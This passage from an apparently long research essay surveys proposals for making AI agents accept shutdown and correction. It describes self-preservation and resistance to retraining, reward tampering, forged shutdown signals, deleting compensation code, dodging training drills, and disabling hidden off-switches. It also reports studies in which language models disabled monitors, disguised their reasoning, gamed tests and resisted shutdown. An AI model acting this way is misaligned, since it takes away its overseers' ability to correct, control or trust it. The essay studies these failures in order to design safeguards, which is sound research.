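The most obvious target for tampering is the reward code. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that understands its own training may see that each of its past successes involved a high number appearing at one location in the computer's memory. Writing the number there directly is easier than earning it. But the programmers might notice, so an agent that maximizes reward must also make sure they can't switch it off or undo the change. The prospect of tampering later therefore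 gives it a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now.

The compensation doesn't remove that reason. If the laboratory agent rewrote the module to give 1,000 at each of its 100 remaining steps, continuing would be worth 100,000. On the first day the critic's estimate would still be 100, so the agent would receive 100 for a press and lose 99,900 overall. Once the critic had caught up, a press would bring the full value of continuing. But the programmers could also restore the old code without touching the button, and the module gives no compensation for that.

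The agent could instead leave the code alone and forge the signal that reports a press. The module would then give it 100 as compensation for future reward it hadn't lost, as in a badly designed shutdown drill. With a learning rate of 0.1, each false press would raise the critic's estimate by a tenth, so the reward for a false press would double about every seven presses. The agent would have less reason to hide a real press if a separate relay cuts the power, because it would stop anyway and lose the compensation.

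The programmers could protect the signal with a secret key. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes discusses a similar idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI values "cryptographic reward tokens" that it can't produce itself. Byrnes thinks this would be only marginally better than a button on the wall. An agent that can edit the reward code could also delete the line that checks the key.

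The last target is the critic's estimate, which sets the size of the compensation. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 just before a press would make shutdown worth ten times as much as continuing. The agent might not need to break into anything to do this, because the critic evaluates whatever the agent is thinking. The agent could dwell on a very good outcome while the programmer reaches for the button. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes suspects that an agent could steer its own learning by choosing its thoughts, even if its software were perfectly secure.

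### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an agent has a motive to do such things. Their analysis, which first appeared in 2019, separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives. They draw each decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. Even when such a path exists, the agent may have no motive.

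In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. Two numbers, each either 1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The user wants diamonds, but the numbers start out rewarding rocks. The agent can flip either number by standing on that number's tile, and if it visits the user, she sets both correctly. A standard agent maximizes whatever reward it will receive, so it sets both numbers to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.

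The remedy is for the agent to score every step of a possible future with its current reward function. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that could rewrite all of their own code, and Everitt and colleagues call it current-reward-function optimization. At step k, the agent adds up R<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) over the future states s<sub>t</sub>, whereas a standard agent adds up R<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>), using whatever function will be in place at time t. Scoring with the current function removes the motive to install an easier one. A future in which the laboratory agent has rewritten its module to reward idleness contains no new cancer treatments, so the current function gives it a low score.

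The user may still change the reward function, and the agent's behaviour depends on whether it plans for that. An agent that takes future changes into account predicts that it will later pursue something else. That is a loss under its present function, so it has a motive to protect that function. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores future changes plans as if all its later actions will serve its present function. It has no reason to avoid the user or change the numbers, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

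The same difference determines what happens to a shutdown button. In the earlier button example, continuing is worth 100, shutdown is worth 0, the chance of a press is 0.1 and blocking it subtracts 1. Here, a press replaces the normal reward function with one that rewards shutting down, without compensation.

| Agent | Rocks and diamonds | Leave the button alone | Block a press |
|---|---|---|---|
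| Uses today's function and considers future changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 90 | 99 |
| Uses today's function and ignores future changes | Accepts correction and collects diamonds | 100 | 99 |

The agent that ignores changes arrives at the same two values as an agent with exact compensation, without receiving any compensation. It also plans as if nobody will press the button, so it neglects the button's upkeep in the same way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a related 2016 result by Everitt, Daniel Filan and two colleagues. They proved that self-modification is safe for an agent that judges futures by its current utility function, but found a risk for an "ignorant" agent, which is indifferent to such changes. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

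Their results depend on assumptions that a shutdown button could easily break. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If pressing the button cuts the power, the world changes whatever the agent does next, and an agent that ignores changes to its reward function can still foresee the power cut and resist it. The programmers would have to make the press change only the reward function and leave the agent to shut itself down. Another is that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which function is installed. The programmers would therefore have to base the compensation on the press, which is an event in the world, and not on the change of function that follows.

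Using today's function doesn't stop the agent from forging the press signal, because that function would accept the forgery too. To address this, Everitt and colleagues consider Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has forged a press knows that nobody touched the button, so a module that could read this belief would withhold the compensation. But the module would have to interpret a learned world model, whose contents can change in meaning. In their example, one model represents 90 percent confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1), and a later one represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresaw this might try to stop its world model from changing, which would also stop it from learning.

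### When the critic overrules the reward

The agents in that analysis evaluate imagined futures with an explicit reward function. A brain-like agent's planner uses the critic instead, so the critic takes the place of the current reward function in the argument. If the critic assigns high value to progress against cancer, it will give a low score to a plan to make the module reward idleness, however much reward the plan would bring. This protects the module against some tampering, but the agent is protecting what its critic has learned, which may differ from what the module's code specifies.

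A person's learned value function can disagree sharply with their innate reward function. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would rate the drug as good, but their value function rates the plan to take it as bad, and they act on the value function's rating. Some people also change the reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. Both have, in effect, edited their reward function to agree with their value function.

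Most people approve of this because they take the patient's side. A programmer who wrote a reward function to shape an agent's desires would be less pleased, because an agent that edits the function is much harder to predict. The edit would be in place before the reward could correct the critic.

The agent can remove a shutdown correction in the same way. Suppose the programmers add the compensation to the module and schedule drills to teach the critic that a button press loses no value. The agent reads the new code before the drills begin. Its world model predicts that after the drills it will stop guarding the button, leaving a 10 percent chance that someone shuts it down before it finishes its work. The present critic values finished work at 100 and shutdown at 0, so accepting the drills is worth 90. If deleting the new line reduces the value by 1, deletion is worth 99, so the agent deletes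 the line.

An agent that can alter its own reward module could delete the line that compensates it for being shut down. This is the original shutdown problem, except that the agent now blocks the compensation instead of the button press. The compensation can't solve it, because the critic has not yet learned anything from it. Deleting the line resembles taking naltrexone, which blocks the reward from drinking, since it removes a reward that would have changed the agent's desires. The agent could also add a penalty for being shut down so that its aversion to shutdown didn't fade, much as disulfiram makes drinking unpleasant.

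The agent might be able to keep its desires from changing without touching the code. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes so as not to become addicted, and calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". The laboratory agent could similarly avoid drills by having a delicate experiment under way whenever one was due. A software agent could also act more directly by setting the critic's learning rate to zero, building a successor with different learning code, or giving itself a button for inspecting each change to its desires and cancelling the ones it disliked. People have little experience of such methods because brain surgery is much harder than editing a program.

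The programmers can also benefit when the agent avoids certain updates. If the agent already had an acceptable attitude to its shutdown button, it might avoid experiences that would spoil that attitude.

### A strong tendency, with exceptions

Byrnes expects agents to resist changes to their desires by default, for the same reason they resist shutdown. His example is a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is making progress on a disarmament project that will take years. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he would lose his motivation and the project would fail.

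Byrnes considers the argument important but not airtight. An agent with desires about the future can have other desires, and some of these may lead it to accept a change or even seek one. People fear brainwashing, and radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. Yet people often welcome the ways their desires change over the decades and say they have grown wiser. Byrnes grants that a cynic would call this rationalization, since nobody has much choice about it, but he still takes it as evidence that an intelligent and ambitious mind need not resist every change. An agent may also want to prevent an update but be unable to.

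The same tendency could help the programmers once the agent has the right desire. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes says he thinks an agent that wants to obey the law would very likely want to keep wanting this, because the main consequence of the desire is obeying the law, which the agent already values. An agent that valued leaving its button alone would probably protect that desire for the same reason. But people often have desires they would rather not have, so an agent could have a desire without wanting to keep it.

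It therefore matters whether the agent comes to endorse its training before it can interfere with it. Byrnes describes a "terrifying handoff" between two reasons for thinking an agent safe. Early in training, its desires are more or less random, but it isn't competent enough to interfere with its own learning. Later it could interfere, and the programmers have to hope that by then it endorses the way they are changing its desires. He leaves out making interference impossible for a highly intelligent agent, because he doesn't consider it realistic.

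For the compensation, this suggests teaching the critic about presses before the agent understands what a reward module is. But an agent at that stage probably has no clear idea of permanent shutdown either, so what the critic learns about presses may not extend to permanent shutdown. If the lesson waits until the agent understands permanent shutdown, the agent may by then be able to refuse the lesson.

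Byrnes also describes a catch-22 that affects the compensation directly. An agent whose critic had learned to predict reward perfectly would find a plan to hack the reward module very appealing and would carry it out. If the critic predicts reward imperfectly, the agent's desires differ from what the reward function specifies. The compensation needs an accurate critic, but a more accurate critic also better predicts how much reward a forged button press would bring.

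### A learner that vetoes its own updates

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) deliberately built this kind of resistance into learning programs. Their method adds a check to an ordinary off-policy learner. When an experience brings a reward that the learner's reward model did not predict, the learner makes two copies of itself and trains them for a while, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both policies with its present reward model and critic, which it holds fixed for the comparison. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

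They tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, all of which offered some way to earn reward without doing the intended task. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the reward for a rock from −1 to 10. Ordinary learners exploited these flaws, while learners with the check performed about as well as programs trained on the intended reward. The check has to account for an update's effects some distance ahead. It was unreliable when the researchers compared the policy just before and after a single update, because behaviour changed only once the critic had begun to assign the exploit a high value, and by then the critic's estimates favoured the change.

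The learner also needs some initial experience without exploits. With none, it did no better than an ordinary learner. In one gridworld, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough in every run. In another, the agent can step into a bucket that makes all the tomatoes it should be watering look watered, and the check worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes. A laboratory agent that could forge its press signal would likewise need a model that distinguished the signal from the press.

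Opryshko and colleagues did not test a shutdown button, but their safeguard against reward hacking would probably also block the shutdown correction if the initial experience includes no presses. The first compensated press would then bring an unexpected reward of 100 and trigger the check. The copy that learns from this experience would guard its button less. The existing critic still treats shutdown as a loss, so it would score that copy lower, and the program would discard the experience.

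If the initial experience included compensated presses, the program might protect the correction instead. But if it had learned to value the press signal, it might also accept experiences with forged signals. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't filter out a flaw the critic already values, and that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences.

### Whether the correction would survive self-improvement

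In 2010, Armstrong considered whether the correction would survive self-modification in an AI with a written utility function. He calls the correction a filter and observes that applying it a second time has no further effect. In the example of the explosives, the filter raised the average utility of the explosion worlds from 5 to 80, matching the other worlds, so a second application would add 80 − 80, or 0. An AI that redesigns itself will adopt a new utility function if it expects this to serve its present one better. Armstrong thought it "feels evident" that an AI with the filter would replace its utility function only with another that had the same balance. The AI might still drop the filter if it had an outside reason to, such as another agent that had sworn to blow up every AI that used it. If the filter were in one central place and easy to verify, the AI would also find it hard to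 remove unnoticed.

He adds that none of this is automatically true. The AI could keep the filter and still defeat its purpose. For example, it could raise the utility of defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place, because the filter leaves those worlds unchanged. An agent that moves to a building without a shutdown button exploits the same gap.

A reward module makes part of Armstrong's advice easy to follow. The compensation takes up a few lines of code, and an outside computer could compare them with a saved copy every minute. But Armstrong was considering an AI that already valued outcomes according to the corrected function when it decided how to change itself. A critic that has not yet learned from the compensation gives the agent no such reason to keep it. The comparison also covers only the code, and the number it reads comes from the critic. The critic changes every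 day as the agent learns, so the programmers couldn't use a saved copy to tell which of those changes the agent had arranged.

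## Other reward designs that accept shutdown

Utility indifference leaves the agent's ordinary reward unchanged and adds a correction when someone presses the shutdown button. The correction is only as accurate as the critic's estimate of the future reward the agent loses, and it gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Several researchers have proposed rewards based on other principles, and two of these proposals have led to experiments on learning agents.

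### A free option to refuse

Hudson's corrigibility transformation first lets the agent ignore its shutdown button. The 2025 paper, revised in August 2026, treats shutdown as one kind of goal update. Each action specifies both what the agent does and whether it will accept or refuse any update that arrives during that action. Refusing carries no penalty and always works, provided the update comes through a channel the programmers have designated.

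An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend anything on cutting the wire or misleading the programmer. All of its resistance now goes through a single bit, which the programmers defined themselves. They can then reward the agent for setting that bit the right way:

reward = (predicted value of the action if the agent refuses updates) + (a small bonus if it accepts them)

The predicted value is calculated from the original goal, as if the agent would keep pursuing it. An agent that accepts updates therefore receives the value it would have expected from refusing them.

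In the earlier example, continuing is worth 100, someone presses the button with probability 0.1, and any interference subtracts 1. The table adds a bonus of 2.

| Action | Original value if it refuses | Original value if it accepts | New reward if it refuses | New reward if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 100 | 90 | 100 | 102 |
| Block a press | 99 | 99 | 99 | 101 |
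| Force a press | 99 | −1 | 99 | 101 |

The agent would refuse to shut down under the original goal but accepts shutdown under the new reward. It leaves the button alone in both cases. The bonus gives it no incentive to cause a press, because it receives the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives.

The new goal has a discount factor of zero, so only the reward for the present choice counts. Otherwise the agent would have an incentive to stay in operation to collect the rewards for its later choices. The agent can still carry out long projects, because the predicted value of an action already includes the action's effects months later. The agent's reward doesn't depend on whether it is still in operation when those effects occur.

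Hudson's formula also handles the coin toss that the 2015 compensation got wrong. The 2015 compensation was calculated as if the button went unpressed, which implied that the coin had landed heads. Hudson's formula instead assumes that the agent refuses to shut down when the button is pressed. This implies nothing about the coin, so the toss is worth 5 whether or not there is an arm that presses the button after tails. The agent also turns down a bet that destroys a million paperclips if somebody presses the button, since refusing to shut down doesn't undo the loss. It would still accept the bet if the loss depended on the agent shutting down, because the formula assumes that it never does.

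For the same reason, the agent does nothing to keep its button working. If a new power supply would raise the value of its work from 100 to 100.1 but also disconnect the button, the agent installs it. Hudson acknowledges that an AI may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect. The transformation removes the agent's motive to disable the button when doing so would lower its reward. If disabling the button would not change its reward, the agent is indifferent, so Hudson advises programmers to ensure that disrupting the equipment lowers the reward at least slightly.

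### What Hudson proves

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if an agent with that goal would choose the same actions even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update through the designated channels. The transformation makes any original goal corrigible, provided that goal places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. It also does not reduce performance before an update arrives, assuming the same action has the same results whichever goal the agent is pursuing. People might break this assumption by treating a corrigible agent differently, though Hudson expects them to cooperate with it more.

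The agent also lets people stop an action partway through. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a plain-language account of the design, gives the example of an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and has begun to take over the world. If its goal were corrigible, someone could stop it by saying "please stop". Hudson proves that, when the agent has a rich enough set of actions, only a goal that rewards the choice itself, without waiting for its results, can have this property.

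The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. If it chooses to rewrite its reward module, the change comes too late to affect the reward for that choice, and later rewards don't count. This also holds for some agents that have mistakenly learned to value the reward number itself.

Hudson extends the design to subagents and successors in two ways. The agent can refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, so it loses nothing by making them correctable. It also receives a penalty for creating any agent that isn't correctable or that might itself create uncorrectable ones. The penalty is larger than the difference between the best and worst predicted values. For example, if those values run from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 ranks every such action below all the others.

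A large penalty can deter only actions that the programmers can detect. Hudson assumes a known list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents and leaves a full definition for later work, but suggests that for now the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. That list would cover a cancer laboratory's agent that trained its own replacement, but not the ordinary software that runs the robot arms or a contract for another company's AI to finish the project.

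### Hudson's experiments

In the first of two gridworlds, the agent crosses two tiles on the way to a goal, and each has a 90 percent chance of shutting it down. The agent can refuse a shutdown request from one tile because that tile is a designated channel. It can avoid shutdown at the other, undesignated tile only by pressing a button that disables the tile. A second button disables the designated tile. Hudson trained five kinds of actor-critic agent 64 times each.

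With both tiles active, the transformed agents shut down at the designated tile in 89 percent of runs, close to the maximum. Ordinary agents did so in 6 percent of runs and refused in most of the others. Rewarding them with 2 for shutting down made no difference, and a reward of 128 raised the figure only to 9 percent. When Hudson removed the option to refuse, the agents pressed the button that disabled the designated tile in 62.5 percent of runs, and none of them shut down there. This supports the idea behind the free refusal, since agents that couldn't refuse found another way to avoid shutdown. When the designated tile was inactive, the transformed agents always reached the goal.

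In the second gridworld, agents get a reward of 1 for every fruit they pick. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that makes the agent avoid unripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, ordinary agents refused about 95 percent of these updates, while transformed agents accepted about 98 percent. Giving agents a large reward for being updated worked almost as well, but these agents often passed up a ripe fruit to reach a supervised one and be updated.

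Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. He warned them in the prompt that another model would monitor their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4 percent of cases. That rate fell to 1.0 percent when the prompt described their goal as the transformed version of passing the tests, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to 0.1 percent. The models still cheated about 90 percent of the time, which is expected because the design changes an agent's attitude to correction but not the rest of its goal.

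Only the prompt differed between these conditions. The result shows that the models could follow a description of the goal, but it provides no evidence about what an agent would learn from the corresponding reward. The gridworld agents did learn from the reward, but in worlds of a few dozen squares and after practising good routes to the goal.

### Putting the refusal bit into a brain-like agent

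A brain-like agent would need two learned estimates of value. A predictor trained on the original reward would estimate the value each plan would have if the agent refused updates. The planner would use a separate critic, trained with a discount factor of zero on that prediction plus the bonus. Nobody appears to have built this, but in Hudson's gridworld agents, one part of the network similarly chose actions while another predicted their value.

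Part of this design would be easy to implement. With every action, the planner could set a flag to accept or refuse shutdown, and the button would stop the agent only if the flag was set to accept. The programmers wouldn't have to find the concept of shutdown in the learned world model. But they would have to let some refusals succeed during training, because the predictor can't otherwise learn what happens after a refusal. Hudson suggests that a choice to accept should take effect only some of the time, much as Orseau and Armstrong let some interruptions fail.

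The design also tolerates a uniform prediction error, which upsets compensation. If the predictor overrates the agent's whole future by 20, every row of the table rises by 20 and the agent's choice stays the same. An error that affects some plans more than others can still change the choice. If the predictor underrates leaving the button alone by 3, that plan scores 99 with the bonus and blocking scores 101, so the agent chooses blocking.

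A backup switch is a bigger problem. Programmers who don't want to rely on a button that the agent can refuse might also install a hidden relay that it can't refuse. If they would use the relay with probability 0.1, leaving it connected has a predicted value of 90 and disabling it has one of 99, so the agent disables the relay if it finds it. This is the correct behaviour in Hudson's first gridworld, where the intended agent disables the undesignated tile and accepts shutdown from the designated one. The programmers would therefore have to designate every off switch they hoped to use and make the agent able to refuse them all.

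Byrnes raised a more general objection when a commenter recommended Hudson's work to him as a starting point for designing reward functions. He distinguished designing a reward function, which requires code that runs, from designing an AI's motivation, which people usually describe in words. Even mathematical descriptions, he said, tend to leave out how to find the parts of a learned world model that correspond to a human or a shutdown switch. If programmers had turned the right motivation into code, they could use that code as the reward, but the agent might still learn something else from it. He asked why they would then need a reward function at all, since they could put the code straight into the planner. Byrnes added that perhaps he should read Hudson's posts more carefully.

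The flag avoids part of this objection, because the programmers define it and the agent doesn't have to learn what it means. The objection applies fully to the penalty for uncorrectable successors, which requires the module to recognize them. It also applies to the zero discount factor. Hudson thinks it reasonable to assume that a network is short-sighted by default and develops long-term goals only if training rewards them. But a brain-like agent rewarded for choosing good cancer experiments would be thinking about curing cancer each time the reward arrived. Its critic could come to value cures, which would give the agent a reason to stay switched on.

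Byrnes's question also suggests putting the formula in the planner. The programmers could have it score each plan as the predictor's value for refusing shutdown, plus 2 if the plan accepts it. No second critic would then have to learn the goal. The rule would also apply from the first day, whereas a compensation in the reward module has no effect until the critic has learned from it. The agent would have no incentive to delete the rule, because it can already refuse without penalty and the time spent on deletion would lower the plan's score. The design would still depend entirely on the predictor, which continues to learn.

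### Comparing only futures of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving agents preferences only between futures in which they shut down at the same time. Such an agent prefers making five discoveries before a midnight shutdown to making three. It has no preference between either of these futures and any future in which it runs until Friday.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If an agent is exactly indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one makes the agent prefer that one. Thornley's agent would still have no preference after the Friday future gained another discovery. He defines having no preference as picking at random between the two options, rather than picking the same one every time. His earlier theorems don't apply to this agent because they assume completeness, which means that the agent can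 rank any two prospects.

Outside simple puzzles, an agent can rarely choose exactly when it will shut down, because each action leads to several possible shutdown times with different probabilities. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, his agent ranks such actions by adding up how well each would turn out for every possible shutdown time, without weighting by the probabilities of those times. The agent acts roughly like a person who is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at any moment.

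Suppose the laboratory agent will stop either tonight or on Friday. If it leaves the button alone, its work will be worth 10 for stopping tonight and 100 for stopping on Friday, a total of 110. Blocking the button would probably keep it running until Friday but would lower each value by 1, for a total of 108. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, no matter how likely a press is.

Unlike an agent with utility indifference, Thornley's agent also prepares for a shutdown. The indifferent agent, which is compensated for a shutdown, chose a long project worth 100 over a safe short one worth 60, even when a press would probably leave the long one unfinished and worthless. Thornley's agent, if it measures the cases with and without a press on the same scale, adds their values. It gets 0 + 100 for the long project and 60 + 60 for the short one, so it chooses the short one.

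Hudson objects that this agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose someone has pressed the button, the relay has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and the agent has a minute left. It could park the robot arm safely, which is worth 5 if it stops tonight and nothing if it runs until Friday. Or it could set up tomorrow's experiment, which is worth nothing if it stops tonight and 100 if it runs until Friday. The totals are 5 and 100, so the agent sets up the experiment and leaves the arm in the air. Programmers could give the later case less weight, but they would have to choose the weights before knowing which cases will be improbable.

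The preferences alone also don't stop an agent from creating subagents that resist shutdown, as the researchers concede in *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post about later experiments. They expect exact copies to share the original's preferences. They also note that the agent won't spend resources hiding its subagents to postpone its own shutdown, so people would probably notice them.

### Training an agent to choose at random

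Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to produce these preferences. The agent goes through the same small task many times and can't remember its earlier attempts. Each time it chooses a run of the same length as before, its reward shrinks. For collecting a coin of value c, it receives

λ<sup>n − (i − 1)/k</sup> × c/m

Here i is the attempt number, n is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, and k is the number of lengths available. m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, so c/m measures how well it did given the run's length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

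Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in its first two attempts. On the third, a perfect long run earns 0.9 and a perfect short run earns 0.9<sup>−1</sup>, or about 1.11. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember what it chose last time. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for such an agent chooses each length half the time and then collects as many coins as that length allows.

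The test environment was a grid where the agent can press a button that extends its run from four steps to eight. Agents with an ordinary reward almost always pressed it. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time, and their randomness averaged 0.99 on a scale where 1 is an even split, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary agents. The agents with the new reward collected 90 percent of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 94 percent for the ordinary agents, and learned about as quickly. The method also worked fairly well without exact knowledge of m. Choices stayed reasonably random when the coin at one length was worth anywhere from a tenth to ten times the coin at the other.

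An agent that chooses randomly between two run lengths might still resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues address this with an analogy. Someone who decides a question by tossing a coin, and then pays to bias the coin, is working against herself, since she could have chosen her preferred option directly. They expect capable agents to avoid such behaviour, but call the argument somewhat speculative.

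Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, replaced the lookup table for each grid with neural networks trained with two actor-critic methods. They had worried that the critic's estimates would swing back and forth, since the reward for the same action depends on attempts the agent can't see. The agents still learned, and in 200 new grids they scored about 0.75 for randomness. They also collected 11 to 18 percent more of the available coins than ordinary agents, possibly because random choices kept them from memorizing the training grids.

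The later post reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 written problems, then gave them 500 problems of a new kind, in which the model could give up some of its score to make a later shutdown more likely. According to *Towards shutdownable agents*, Qwen made this trade with an average probability of 0.62 before the training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's average fell from 0.42 to 0.23. This is better evidence than the coin grids, because the models had practised only choices with certain outcomes. But a probability of 0.30 is high for a safety measure, and Llama also became reluctant to delay its shutdown in cases where the theory requires it to.

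The preferences Thornley proposes fit a brain-like agent poorly. Such an agent's critic gives every plan a single number, which puts all plans in one ranking, but Thornley's preferences require a separate ranking for each shutdown time. His reward would at most make the critic's numbers fluctuate. The training also requires the agent to forget each attempt before the next. In the laboratory, programmers could restore the agent from a saved copy before each attempt and postpone all learning until the series of attempts was over. They couldn't do this once the agent was at work and learning every day.

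Designers could instead write the addition rule into the planner. For each plan, the critic would estimate the value if the agent stopped tonight, tomorrow, or on Friday, and ordinary code would add the estimates. The critic would need training on runs of every length. Its estimates for improbable shutdown times would be among its least reliable, but the rule gives them the same weight as the others.

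Thorstad thinks the approach sacrifices too much performance. In the coin grids, the trained agent presses the extension button only half the time, even if a longer run would let it collect a thousand times as many coins. The researchers' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that ran for the same length of time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss would matter in the laboratory whenever everyone wanted a longer run, for example if the agent needed to ask for another week to finish a drug trial.

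### Agents that want to stop

Programmers could also make shutdown the agent's goal and have the agent work to earn it. Thornley and colleagues trace this proposal to Martin, Everitt and Hutter, and to the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, who published *Shutdown-Seeking AI* in 2025.

A reward module that makes the agent favor shutdown would take very little code. It could output −1 at every step and nothing after shutdown, and the programmers would press the button once the agent had finished its task. A critic would quickly learn to value shutdown above continued work. If it predicts 30 more steps of work, its estimate is −30, and a press that ends the run produces a prediction error of 0 + 0 − (−30) = 30, so the agent learns to value whatever led to the press.

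The same simplicity makes the design hard to use. Martin and colleagues showed that an agent with only negative rewards shuts down as soon as it can, so the programmers have to keep the button out of its reach. Thornley and colleagues warn that such an agent might misbehave on purpose to get shut down. A month of honest work is worth −30 to the agent, while smashing a freezer full of samples might get it shut down the same afternoon for −1. They also warn that it might do serious harm to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on. Shutdown drills would strengthen the motive to prevent a restart, since each one would teach the agent that people restart it and the negative rewards resume.

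A milder version, proposed by David Dalrymple in 2022, gives the agent a utility function that covers only a limited period, after which the agent prefers to shut down. Thornley and colleagues doubt that any period is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. In a brain-like agent, the reward module could easily stop giving reward at the deadline, but a critic that had learned to assign high value to progress against cancer would still do so afterward.

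### Valuing human control along the way

Byrnes has sketched an agent that cares about more than the outcomes of its plans. It scores each plan separately on how well it fits the idea that there will eventually be many paperclips and how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks the plan that does well on both.

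The word "remain" is essential because an agent that only wanted humans to end up in control could take over now and hand power back in a century. The preference has to apply to the whole course of a plan, so no ranking of final outcomes can express it.

In the laboratory example, suppose that cutting the wire scores 99 for progress against cancer and 0 for human control, while leaving it alone scores 90 for progress and 100 for control. With equal weights, the averages are 49.5 and 95, so the agent leaves the wire alone. The agent would also have a reason to repair a broken relay, whereas compensation and Hudson's basic design give it none. But if the score for cancer research has no upper limit, a plan that scores 1,000 for research and 0 for human control averages 500, and the agent would choose it.

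Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, handles such trade-offs by ranking five separate goals. In order of priority, the agent defers to people, preserves their access to the off switch, tells the truth, avoids large side effects, and pursues its task, whose reward is capped. The weights are so far apart that no success at the task can make up for a loss of deference. With priorities this strict, the programmers would have to keep the agent from spending all its time checking the switch, a problem that Soares and colleagues feared.

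Neither proposal is yet a reward function. "The humans will remain in control" is a concept in the agent's world model, and the reward module has no direct connection to it. The programmers would have to find the concept and set its value in the critic, or train a predictor to recognize thoughts about humans losing control and penalize them, as with the thought-based rewards described earlier. Either way, they would have to decide whether persuading the programmer not to press the button leaves her in control. Byrnes has since come to doubt that anyone can define human control for a brain-like AGI.

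### Shutdown tests on language models

Nobody can test these designs on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have tested how language models respond to shutdown. In a 2026 study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Some models found a way to carry on, including Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which did so in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

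Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2 percent of runs or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When instructed that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance in three leading models disappeared when the instructions also explained how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to account for much of the resistance.

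*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models comply with a shutdown request inserted into the record of a programming task. The study ran 63,000 trials on seven models, inserting requests at different points in 150 tasks and conversations. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of trials, depending on the type of task, and the highest single rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and continued anyway, often explaining that the task came first or was nearly done.

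Without the signature check, most models complied less often, and Qwen's failure rate on one set of tasks rose to 47.5 percent. Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in files the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests, and Qwen stopped for none. Strangers can easily stop a model that obeys every shutdown message, but making the model more suspicious may lead it to ignore its own operator.

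We can learn little about reward corrections from these results. A language model reads a shutdown request as text and weighs it against its other instructions, and no module adds reward to make up for what it would lose by shutting down. Biyani and colleagues note that they tested only whether models comply once a request arrives, so a model that talked its operator out of making the request would still have scored perfectly. Preventing such requests is the behaviour that utility indifference and Hudson's transformation are meant to remove. The tests also cover only goals given in the prompt, while the concern about a brain-like agent is the goals its critic has learned.

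The signature results apply to other architectures, because any agent needs a way to tell a real request from a false one. A wire from the button to the reward module does this if the agent can't forge its signal. The method could also carry over, with programmers interrupting a brain-like agent at many points in ordinary work and looking for situations where it stops complying. Biyani and colleagues propose putting the off switch inside the task, where the agent can tamper with it. That would come closer to testing the reward designs.

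### A narrower shutdown problem

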